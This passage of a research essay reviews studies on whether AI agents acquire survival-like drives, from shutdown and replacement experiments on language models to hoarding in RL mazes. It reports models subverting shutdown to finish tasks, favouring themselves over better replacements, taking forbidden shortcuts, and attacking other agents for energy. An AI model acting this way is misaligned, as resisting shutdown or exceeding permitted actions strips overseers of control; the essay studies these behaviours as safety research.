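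Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress that they measured the models' behaviour rather than their motives, and that what a model writes is uncertain evidence of why it acted. They also say their results don't by themselves confirm the theory of instrumental convergence. The agents took shortcuts for the tasks they had been given, whereas the theory is that agents with very different final goals would end up seeking the same things.

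### When there is always another task

Someone who supervises such an agent may reply that the distinction makes no practical difference. An agent that always has more work to do can always use more credits and always has a reason to keep running. The average-reward version of Turner's theorem has no last step. While the work continues, a planner may do exactly the same things as an agent with a real appetite.

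A planner can keep collecting resources even when more work is only possible. In the earlier example, a full tank was worth about 0.82 to the vehicle when a trip lay ahead. If the vehicle estimates only a 10% chance of another trip, the tank is still worth about 0.08, so the vehicle should fill up whenever stopping reduces its reward by less than that. This looks like hoarding to an observer who knows that the trips are over. A language model that has learned to expect another request may be hard to convince that its work is over.

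The cause of the behaviour matters most when someone wants to change it. Chin argues that if it comes from incentives, developers should change the agent's goals, information, available actions and supervision, whereas an internal motive would require them to restrain the internal state itself. In a small follow-up to the benchmark, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, with the official route blocked. Each of three changes cut this to 4 of 18: a general reminder about policy, a specific rule in the prompt, and an approved way to report the problem and have the report count as finishing the task.

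The approved report is the most informative of the three because it removed the agent's need for the shortcut, and 14 of the 18 runs ended with an approved report. But the reminder worked equally well overall without removing that need. With the reminder, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from seven cases in nine to none, but Gemini 3 Flash went only from six to four.

An agent that seeks resources only while they are useful may be no safer than one with an appetite for them. An agent whose appetite has a set point stops once it reaches that point, but a planner with an open-ended goal might have a use for every resource it can get. Tarsney's results suggest that, under most goals, an agent would have reason to take near-absolute power if it came within reach. Changing the incentives in that situation would be much harder than adding a form for reporting problems.

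The two kinds of agent should behave differently when their work ends or changes. A planner that gathered credits only for its tasks has no reason to object when its operators reclaim them after the last task, or to look for credits in a new task that doesn't need any. An agent that wants credits for their own sake has a reason to object and to keep looking. Operators who plan to retire an agent, or to move it to other work with its memory and permissions intact, therefore need to know which kind they have.

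## The case that survival-like behaviour comes from human text

Language models learn to write by predicting text from people who got hungry, fell ill, feared death and saved for old age. According to the fourth view, this is enough to explain why a language model sometimes acts hungry or frightened. Training doesn't have to reward survival, because people have already described what hungry and frightened creatures do, and the model has learned to continue such descriptions.

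Human text describes selfish people, but also parents who go without food so that their children can eat, so a model that copies it should protect others as well as itself. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which AI models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that this came from a general aversion to harming other agents, which the models may have learned from human data. An agent that avoids shutdown only to finish its own task has no obvious reason to keep another agent running.

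### Characters learned from text

The most developed version of this view is in *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to continue all kinds of documents. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it has to keep track of what each wants, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and an AI assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, this post-training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those the model can already simulate.

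*The Persona Selection Model* describes post-training as updating a probability distribution over characters, with each training example as evidence. If $c$ is a character, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the response that training reinforces, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

When training rewards a response, the characters likely to give it gain weight and the others lose weight. Suppose a model starts with 20% of its weight on a character who never gives up and 80% on one who stops when things get difficult. Easy questions, which both answer equally well, leave the weights unchanged. But if the stubborn character solves a hard programming problem 60% of the time and the other solves it 40% of the time, each solved problem multiplies the stubborn character's odds by 1.5. Its weight rises to 27% after one success and about 94% after ten.

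On this account, text and RL can both contribute to the same behaviour. The model learns the stubborn character from text, and RL makes it play that character more often. If stubborn characters in books also tend to resist being replaced, RL could make the model more likely to resist replacement too, even though no task rewarded it. But the calculation is idealized, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat further training as only this kind of updating.

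Some of the researchers' evidence is hard to explain by reward. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as if it were human. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Anthropic's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

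*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the influence of text by pre-training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misbehaving AIs noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while extra documents about well-behaved ones cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Because the researchers controlled the text, this is much stronger evidence than a human-sounding phrase in a chatbot's answer. But the study looked at misalignment in general and at writing about AI, so it doesn't show that models learn to fear death from reading about people.

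Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant character explains everything a model does. They point out that networks with random starting weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through RL, with no human games to copy, so RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without any character. They also describe how post-training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it could learn to switch to whichever character held their attention. The system would then have a drive for engagement even if none of its characters did.

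They expect more post-training to create more opportunities for this, but they hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Agents that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents in a simulated world, a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources. An agent could see the 5-by-5 area around it and exchange messages within a 7-by-7 area. Each move used 2 units of energy, standing still used 1 and reproducing used 150, while stepping onto a source added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could give energy to their neighbours, or kill them and take their energy.

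The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive, yet the agents still foraged. In a rich environment where GPT-4o-mini agents could reproduce, their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. With the population capped at 60, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and reached the cap, whereas GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. An agent standing still would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could roughly double that. In another version, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

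In a separate experiment, a single agent was told to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in one condition and crossed a poison zone in the other, where the prompt included a warning that an agent stepping on poison would die soon. The table gives the share of trials in which agents attacked in the first experiment and followed the instruction in the second.

| Model | Attacked, default prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison |
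|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of the default trials, although this brought its own death closer.

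These percentages rest on very few trials. Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many they ran, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the spreads they report for energy sharing also fit six trials per cell. GPT-4o's drop from 83.3% to 16.7% would then be a drop from five attacks to one. If the framing made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time. For a model that never attacked in six trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true attack rate extends up to 46%.

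The models that killed for energy were not the ones that avoided the poison, though they should have been if each model had one general survival drive of a certain strength. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always walked into the poison when told to, while GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked but usually refused to cross. Even the models that always complied got only about half as far north as on the safe path, so the poison may well have stopped them before they reached the treasure. A model that expected this could have refused because it saw no way to finish the task, rather than to preserve itself.

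The effect of the game framing is also open to interpretation. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in a "game" because its usual aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct, which has nothing to protect when nothing real is at stake. But the result fits a model that acts out whatever scene the prompt describes at least as well, since desperate people in a famine behave differently from people playing a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack rate didn't change at all. (For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text contradicts its own table about which framing eliminated the attacks.)

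The prompt also contained many elements of a survival story. It included the words "die" and "kill", each agent's age as "steps survived", the names of its parent and descendants, and a request for its "thoughts and feelings". The researchers saw similar behaviour when they used milder wording for the attack action, but they kept the other elements.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that pre-training on human text gave the models survival heuristics. Their design can't show this, because all eight were commercial models that had also been through post-training. The researchers didn't test any model before post-training or compare models trained on different text. Their results fit the view that the behaviour comes from human text, but they would look the same if it came from post-training.

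### Whether RL adds anything

The InstrumentalEval benchmark addresses this question more directly. The work behind it examines whether RL-based language models are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models that developers have tuned on human preferences between answers. In the version described in the UK AI Security Institute's *InstrumentalEval*, a model answers prompts designed to draw out behaviour such as evading shutdown or copying itself. A second model then labels each answer as instrumental or not.

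In the institute's version of the benchmark, the grader labelled 53.9% of GPT-4o's answers instrumental. The rate was 95% for prompts about evading shutdown, 85% for those about running several copies and zero for those about deception. GPT-4o is a chat model that OpenAI tuned largely on human preferences, so a model can score high on this benchmark without RL on long tasks.

A higher score for an RL-trained model would be the best evidence so far that RL adds something to what models learn from text, but it would be hard to interpret. Models from different developers also differ in size, pre-training text and safety training. Preference tuning may itself lower the score. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tuning can teach a model to deny self-preservation motives while still acting on them. The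 grading is also noisy. On prompts about strategically appearing aligned, GPT-4o scored 36% in the institute's version and 64% in the original code.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) follows a single model, OLMo-3, through post-training, which avoids the problem of comparing unrelated models. OLMo-3 went through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference optimization, and then RL with rewards that a program can verify. Preference optimization shifted a net ten of the 76 tasks towards instrumental answers. Early RL also raised the rate of instrumental answers, but by the end of RL the rate had fallen below its level after supervised fine-tuning.

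In this one model, the final effect of RL was the opposite of what the benchmark's title suggests, although a test at an early checkpoint would have agreed with the title. OLMo-3's RL mostly rewarded single answers, so the result may not apply to agents trained on tool-use tasks that take hours.

### Shutdown and replacement

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that, in more than 100,000 trials across thirteen language models, several models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. According to Chin, the research group Palisade, which first reported the behaviour, suggested that RL on mathematics and coding might be part of the cause.

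Rajamanoharan and Nanda offered a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). In their version of the experiment, a user gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems, and partway through the model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. The model went straight ahead and asked only 7% of the time, by a strict measure that counted saving its answers first as non-compliance. A warning at the start that a shutdown might come, and that the model must allow it, raised the figure to 84%.

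The model's written reasoning showed it trying to finish the maths or keep its work so far. So the researchers told it explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and it complied in all 1,000 trials. It still complied when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Under the same instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 trials each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had handed in their answers.

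A threat to be wiped and replaced should frighten a character copied from human stories. The threat made no difference, which is evidence against a strong fear of death in these models, whether from text or from RL. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a weak preference for continuing to exist. The models may also have realized that the threat wasn't real.

A commenter on the post objected that the models could have worked out that shutdown gets in the way of most goals but given more weight to a clear instruction. The commenter expects long-horizon RL to strengthen that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that a model can resist shutdown because it would interrupt its current task, without having learned to preserve itself in general. This simpler explanation accounts for all the experiment's results, and it resembles the finding in *Instrumental Choices* that agents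 took forbidden shortcuts mostly when the official route was blocked.

Migliarini and colleagues removed the unfinished task and asked models to decide on a software upgrade. In each of 1,000 scenarios, the same model compared the same benchmark scores twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed replacement. The replacement's average score was always higher, by up to five percentage points. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model chose to keep the current system when playing that role, but chose to replace it when playing the replacement. A model that decided only on the basis of the scores would have a rate of zero.

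The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. When biased models played the old system, they brought up integration costs and operational risks that the prompt hadn't mentioned, but they dismissed these when they played the newcomer. When the researchers asked for a judgment without assigning either role, the models' answers mostly matched the ones they gave as the newcomer. The distortion in the most biased models therefore came mainly from playing the system that faced replacement.

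Two versions of Qwen3-30B share a base model, and the one with RL-based reasoning showed less of this bias, scoring 33.2% against 76.6% for the ordinary version. The whole difference may come from the RL version reasoning at length before it answers, rather than from the RL training itself. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, switching off the reasoning with no change in training raised the rate from 41.6% to 85.6%, a gap of nearly the same size.

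Describing the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old model also lowered the rate, from 76.6% to 67.9% in the ordinary Qwen3-30B and from 33.2% to 16.7% in the reasoning version. These models defended whichever system the prompt told them they were, and argued for scrapping that same system when given the opposite role. This looks more like role-play than attachment to a particular system, although a model playing a character that fears replacement may still act on that fear if someone lets it decide.

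### Self-preservation taught by example

Developers can instil this behaviour without any RL, whatever its source in commercial models. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on single exchanges in which an assistant argued that its continued operation was worth preserving. In one example, the assistant was asked whether it was alive. It said that it was not alive biologically, then explained that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work.

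They then tested the model in 36 interactive scenarios about shutdown, replacement, migration, lockout and deactivation. An auditing model talked to it for up to eight turns, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions. In one scenario, the fine-tuned model ran a university help desk during a change of accounts, and the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note. The fine-tuned model kept recommending that the university leave it available throughout the change. The judge model scored this 8 for clear advocacy without refusal or deception.

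The effect was strongest when the training responses spelled out the assistant's own stake in continuing. A weaker version removed that stake but kept practical arguments for leaving the assistant running. The experiment therefore compares more and less explicit reasons, and doesn't show what happens when the responses give none.

The model was never rewarded for surviving and was trained only on single replies, yet the behaviour carried over to longer conversations in new settings. A tendency learned by imitation can therefore look much like a drive on the new-task test. However, all 36 scenarios raised the possibility that the assistant would lose its role, so they don't show whether the model would try to preserve itself without such a prompt.

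It may not last through further training either. In a related experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy took a larger model that fine-tuning had made less prone to self-interested misbehaviour and continued training it on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst point the model had lost 88% of the change, compared with 39% for a model that had first trained on documents about the intended outlook. The results suggest that text learned earlier in training has a more lasting effect, but each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers didn't test whether either behaviour would survive RL.

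### Separating text from RL

To tell whether survival-like behaviour comes from human text or from RL, an experimenter would have to test the same base model before and after RL on long tasks, with the same prompts and the same amount of reasoning. A third copy, trained to imitate examples of similar tasks, would show how much of any change comes from extra training in general. The tests could measure whether the model attacks when resources are scarce, resists being replaced, or wraps up work early near a context limit.

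If text is the source, the behaviour should already be present before RL and should change with the pre-training text. If long-task RL creates it, it should be weak beforehand and grow with RL, even in a model trained on little text about hunger or death. Repeating the comparison on models with different pre-training text, as Tice and colleagues did for misalignment, would also show whether text and RL act together, with RL amplifying a character that only some of the models had learned. The OLMo-3 study comes closest to this design, and it shows why experimenters should test at several points during RL, not just at the end.

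## Whether agents keep collecting resources they no longer need

Agents that learn maze games from scratch aren't trained on human text, so any hoarding can't come from it. Designers also decide what each object in the game is useful for and can make it useless at test time. These games therefore offer the most direct evidence on whether rewarding an agent for one thing can leave it with a drive to pursue another.

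### Keys with nothing left to open

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent collects keys and opens chests by reaching them. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes reversed that ratio, so half the keys were useless.

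The agent still routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. The spare keys earned it nothing, and fetching them delayed the reward for the chests. The game displays pictures of the agent's keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures while a chest was still unopened. A planner that valued keys only for opening chests would have no reason to do that.

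Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to collect as many keys as it could and to visit chests occasionally. This works well in the training mazes, where chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. They suggest that keys may also have been easier to learn from, because keys are a less sparse target than opened chests.

The agent trained extensively, for 200 million steps on 100,000 different mazes, and its discount factor of 0.999 gave it a long horizon of about 1,000 steps. But the size of the effect is unclear because the paper reports average reward, not how many keys the agent collected.

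Every maze was new, so the agent can't have been repeating a memorized route. But its behaviour could still have been a learned response to the sight of a key, since it had practised finding keys in unfamiliar mazes. The network had no memory and chose each move from the current picture alone, so a rule as simple as "head for any key in view" could explain nearly everything it did. A stricter version of the new-route test would offer keys through an action the agent hadn't practised, such as trading for them.

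The agent may also have been unable to tell when it had enough keys. Extra keys are useless once it holds as many as there are chests left. Training never required the agent to compare these two quantities on the screen, because chests always outnumbered keys. An agent that valued only chests but couldn't make this comparison would also collect too many keys, though it probably wouldn't chase pictures of keys it already had.

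### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Keys and Chests is an example of goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skill but appeared to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that bumped into walls after the change would have lost its skill.

To draw the line precisely, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

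On the left, $R$ runs over the goals an agent might have, and $\eta(R)$ is how plausible each goal is in advance. On the right, $d$ runs over mechanical rules that map the agent's observations to moves. An agent counts as pursuing the wrong goal if it earns little reward and the left-hand number is usually larger than the right-hand one.

The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with paths they had generated themselves. Some paths led reliably to where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced these paths. The probability was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

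By this measure, an agent that always returns to where the goal used to be is pursuing a goal, though a psychologist might well call this a habit. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that its definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to have a "desire" for it. An example of goal misgeneralization therefore doesn't show whether the agent has a habit or a drive-like motivation.

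Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that a trained agent's actions can conflict with its own value estimates. In the video game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the training levels, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. The value function, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through, away from the spot with the highest value.

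In one experiment, an agent's policy had learned to move right, while its value function had learned to favour the wall. Keys and Chests used the same training method, so the tendency to gather keys had to be in the policy, whatever the value function had learned. This complicates the idea that an agent keeps seeking a resource because its value function still assigns the resource a high value.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

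Shah and colleagues varied the length of training episodes in their monster gridworld. On a 14 by 14 grid, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks up and loses 1 each time it collides with a monster while holding no shields. If it has a shield, the collision destroys one shield and the monster. The grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples, and the agent can carry up to ten shields. It sees the whole grid and the number of shields it holds.

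The best policy is to collect mainly shields while there are monsters and mainly apples afterwards. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw a grid without them. During testing, agents often destroyed every monster, after which shields were useless.

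Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples as a result. Those trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Both groups picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random, which suggests that they neither sought nor avoided them.

More training of the same kind would probably not have helped. Every agent had trained for at least three billion steps, and its performance had levelled off by then. For the agents with the shortest episodes, that is at least 120 million episodes, none of which rewarded a shield directly. The researchers trained ten agents for each episode length, dropped the best and the worst, and tested the other eight for 100 episodes each.

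However, the agents' preference for shields was only partial. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fit the short episodes, from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are around, and place these agents in the middle. Collecting shields may also have been a sensible precaution, because the agents had rarely seen a grid without monsters and had little chance to learn that monsters don't come back. The usefulness test requires that an agent can detect that the resource is now worthless, and it isn't clear that these agents could.

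Longer episodes removed the hoarding here, the opposite of what one would expect if long tasks alone made agents keep wanting things that were no longer useful. But lengthening the episodes changed both how far ahead rewards could matter and what the agents experienced. The change in experience is probably the cause, because agents with 100 steps saw what happens after the last monster dies, and doubling the length again made almost no difference.

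An experiment could separate the two causes by keeping episodes at 25 steps and starting some of them without monsters. If the hoarding disappeared, the agents had needed experience of episodes without monsters, not more time. The reverse experiment would use 200-step episodes in which new monsters keep arriving. Agents trained that way would never see shields become useless, and they might hoard at least as much as the agents with short episodes. Long tasks in which fuel or money always remains useful are more like this second experiment.

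In another of the group's experiments, an agent learned restraint without ever starting a new episode. It received a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped, on a grid that held at most ten. Under the researchers' formula, a new tree had about a 29% chance of appearing at each step when nine trees were standing, 9% when one was left and one in a million when there were none. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared most of its grids completely and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop readily when there were seven or more trees and to leave them alone when there were fewer.

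This agent was rewarded only for cutting down trees, and it kept the stock up because that brought more reward later. An observer might still think it had a set point for trees, which supports the point that a steady level doesn't prove a regulated need. The experiment also shows that further learning can correct excessive collecting if the agent can recover from its mistake. When the researchers set the lowest regrowth rate to zero, the agent still destroyed the forest and could never recover.

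### How many exceptions training needs

If agents hoard a resource because they never saw it lose its use in training, adding a few examples where it does should prevent the hoarding. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many examples it takes. They rebuilt Keys and Chests on a 13-by-13 grid. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, but a small share had 10 keys and 3 chests, so at least seven keys were useless. They varied that share from one maze in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained agents with no such mazes and with only such mazes. They then tested the agents separately on mazes with many keys and mazes with few.

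With ordinary training, agents kept prioritizing keys until about 10% of the mazes were key-rich. The researchers also measured how many keys these agents carried, to check that they hadn't just become incompetent. An agent can use at most three keys in a key-rich maze, so carrying more suggests that it is collecting too many. As the training mix changed, the number of keys carried and the loss of reward changed together.

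This result bears on whether the original agent could recognize that it had enough keys. The new agents used a similar kind of network and learned to stop over-collecting when training gave them enough incentive to. They may not have learned to count, since a rough rule such as "go for the chests when there are many keys around" might be enough.

The threshold depends on the task. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another maze from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Training for much longer made agents in that maze slightly more robust and did not entrench the wrong goal, though this is weak evidence about key collecting.

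A short calculation explains why rare exceptions have so little effect. Scale rewards so that every maze pays between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes where pursuing the wrong goal costs reward. Suppose an agent does perfectly in all the other mazes and earns nothing in these. Its average reward is then at most $\alpha$ below the best possible:

$$V(\pi) \geq V^* - \alpha$$

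If the share is 1% and training stops once an agent scores within 0.01 of the best score, this agent is good enough. The theorem shows only that training can end with this agent. Which acceptable agent training finds depends on what the network learns most easily.

The penalty for hoarding keys can be far smaller than this worst case. With the study's discount factor of 0.999, a 40-step detour to fetch useless keys lowers the value of the next chest by about 4%. If only one maze in a hundred is key-rich, the average loss is roughly 0.04%, as long as the agent still opens its chests before the 128-step limit.

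The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested makes the rare mazes count for more. An agent's regret in a maze $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible result there and its own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

During training, a second program searches for mazes where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them. If an agent could open three chests but opens only one because it keeps collecting keys, its regret in that maze is large, however rare such mazes are. The program therefore keeps giving the agent key-rich mazes until its performance improves. In the ideal version, the agent reaches the smallest possible worst-case regret, and the researchers prove that it then performs close to optimally on any mix of the available mazes.

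When the researchers tried the simpler method of choosing the mazes with the lowest scores, the agents didn't become competent in any kind of maze. Some mazes have no reachable chest, so every agent scores zero there and has nothing to learn. The better method uses regret, which is zero in these mazes, so it skips them.

The strongest version of the remedy prevented hoarding even when only one maze in 100,000 was key-rich. It also edited existing mazes to make similar ones, so it could turn one useful maze into many. When the researchers let these edits change the numbers of keys and chests freely, this version could fill training with key-rich mazes even if the original set contained none.

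However, the remedy requires knowing the best possible score. The strongest version calculated it exactly by comparing 21,600 orders in which an agent could collect the keys and chests. When the program used the agent's best score so far instead, the method did worse than ordinary training. Agents seldom do well by chance in a maze with only three chests, so the program underestimated what was possible there and chose the wrong mazes. For most real tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible score, which limits the remedy's usefulness at present.

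The new version of the game also can't show what agents do once keys are useless, because an episode ends as soon as the agent has opened every chest it can. Hoarding therefore appears only as a delay in opening the chests. The vehicle in the earlier example kept gathering fuel after its last trip, but this game ends just before the equivalent point.

### Preferences that survive a change of goal

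A lasting motivation should also survive when the agent moves on to another task. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained most of them to reach a different one. Each stage lasted three million steps. There were 12 possible first goals and 8 possible second goals, which gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

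They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 24 test objects, some with colours or shapes the agents had never trained on, made 276 pairs, and the researchers ran 100 episodes for each. The agents had never had to make such choices in training, so they might have chosen erratically.

Their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and assumed that the agent picks object A over object B with probability

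$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two objects with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an object whose score is 1 higher has about a 73% chance. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.7% of those held-out pairs, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score. This shows that an agent's preferences formed a fairly stable ranking, but it doesn't mean that the researchers could predict 89.7% of the choices from the agent's training history.

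Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent that had learned to seek crosses still valued them after training on a goal that wasn't a cross. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent valued that feature more than if only the second goal had included it, and valued the new goal's other feature less.

To explain this, Brown and Young built a model in which each feature has a value and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until the goal is worth enough, and then stops. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn and a goal must reach a value of 2, training first on a red cross gives the following results:

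| Second goal | Red | Cross | Black | Ring | Old goal (red cross) | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Black ring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

A black ring shares nothing with the old goal, so the agent learns to value it without changing its old values. A red ring is already worth 1 because it is red. Training only has to add another 1, split between red and ring, so the agent ends up valuing its old goal more than its new one. The value of crosses doesn't fall, because the agent sees no crosses in the second stage and can't learn that they no longer earn a reward.

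The full model, which has 57 fitted parameters, lets some features be easier to learn than others and training on one feature affect another. Brown and Young used it to predict the preferences of 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. Predictions were worse when the model ignored everything before the last stage, which confirms that the earlier goal mattered. They were almost as good as the full model's when it ignored just the order of the stages, so the order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

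These results are good evidence that RL on a new goal doesn't automatically erase an old one, but weaker evidence of a drive. The researchers trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, with one kind of network and at most two stages. The mazes also contain no resource that an agent could consume or store, and reaching an object ends the episode, so a preference for crosses can't turn into hoarding.

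### Needs that can be switched off

Compared with the five tests, the maze experiments are strongest on the first and have nothing to offer on two of the others:

| Test | Keys and Chests, both versions | Monster gridworld | Two-stage mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness removed | Yes for spare keys, but other keys still have a use | Yes, though agents may not know that monsters are gone for good | Partly: the old goal stops paying, but agents may never see it fail |
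| New route | Partly: new mazes, same way of collecting | Partly: new positions, same way of collecting | Partly: new mazes, same way of reaching objects |
| Deprivation varied | No | No | No |
| New task | No: same game with a different mix | No: same game for longer | Partly: a new goal in the same kind of maze |
| Internal state located | No | No | No: the model's values come from choices, not from inside the network |

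The agents in these games can lack keys or shields, but they have no recurring needs such as hunger, and none of the experimenters changed an agent's stock to see whether it would then seek more or less. Survival games are better suited to that test. In Crafter, for example, a character's food, water and rest levels fall while it explores and gathers materials. If the reward covered only exploring or building, food would be just a means to those ends, unlike in the homeostatic agents, whose designers wrote the need into the reward.

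To remove an agent's hunger, an experimenter could hold its food level at full and watch whether it still eats. Continued eating would show that the behaviour no longer depended on need, as when an agent eats out of habit or hoards. But the experimenter would learn little if the agent stopped, because a planner and an agent with a hunger-like drive should both stop eating when full.

A more informative test would let the food level keep falling but remove the harm that follows when it reaches zero. A planner that knows the harm is gone should ignore the falling level and continue its task, while an agent with a drive should still look for food when the level is low.

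The agent must be able to learn that an empty stomach is now harmless, or its caution would look like a drive. A fixed network without memory, like the one in the original Keys and Chests, couldn't learn this during the test. The experimenter could give the agent memory and a few harmless periods with an empty stomach before counting its meals. Or training could include a visible sign, such as a coloured border, in episodes where hunger does no damage. But the agent would then have practised ignoring hunger, and the monster gridworld suggests that such practice may remove the tendency the experimenter hopes to find. The agent would therefore have to learn the sign with one need, such as thirst, and be tested with another.

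## Whether trained agents represent their own needs

The maze experiments inferred what agents valued from where they went. Neuroscientists have studied hunger more directly, by stimulating the cells that drive it. An artificial network should be easier to examine than a brain, because researchers can record every unit and set it to any value. Interpreting the recordings is harder than making them, because a network can carry information about the agent's energy level without using that information.

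### Reading and changing an energy level

Suppose an agent searches mazes for treasure while a bar on its screen shows how much energy it has left. Only treasure earns reward, but the agent dies if the bar reaches zero. At each step, its network turns the picture into a list of activity values, $h$. A researcher records these lists along with the true energy level and fits a probe, a simple formula that estimates the energy from the activity:

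$$\hat{e} = w \cdot h + b$$

Fitting picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize the probe's errors. For example, with two activity values of 1 and 0.5, weights of 30 and 40, and a constant of 10, the probe's estimate is 30 × 1 + 40 × 0.5 + 10 = 60, or 60% of full energy.

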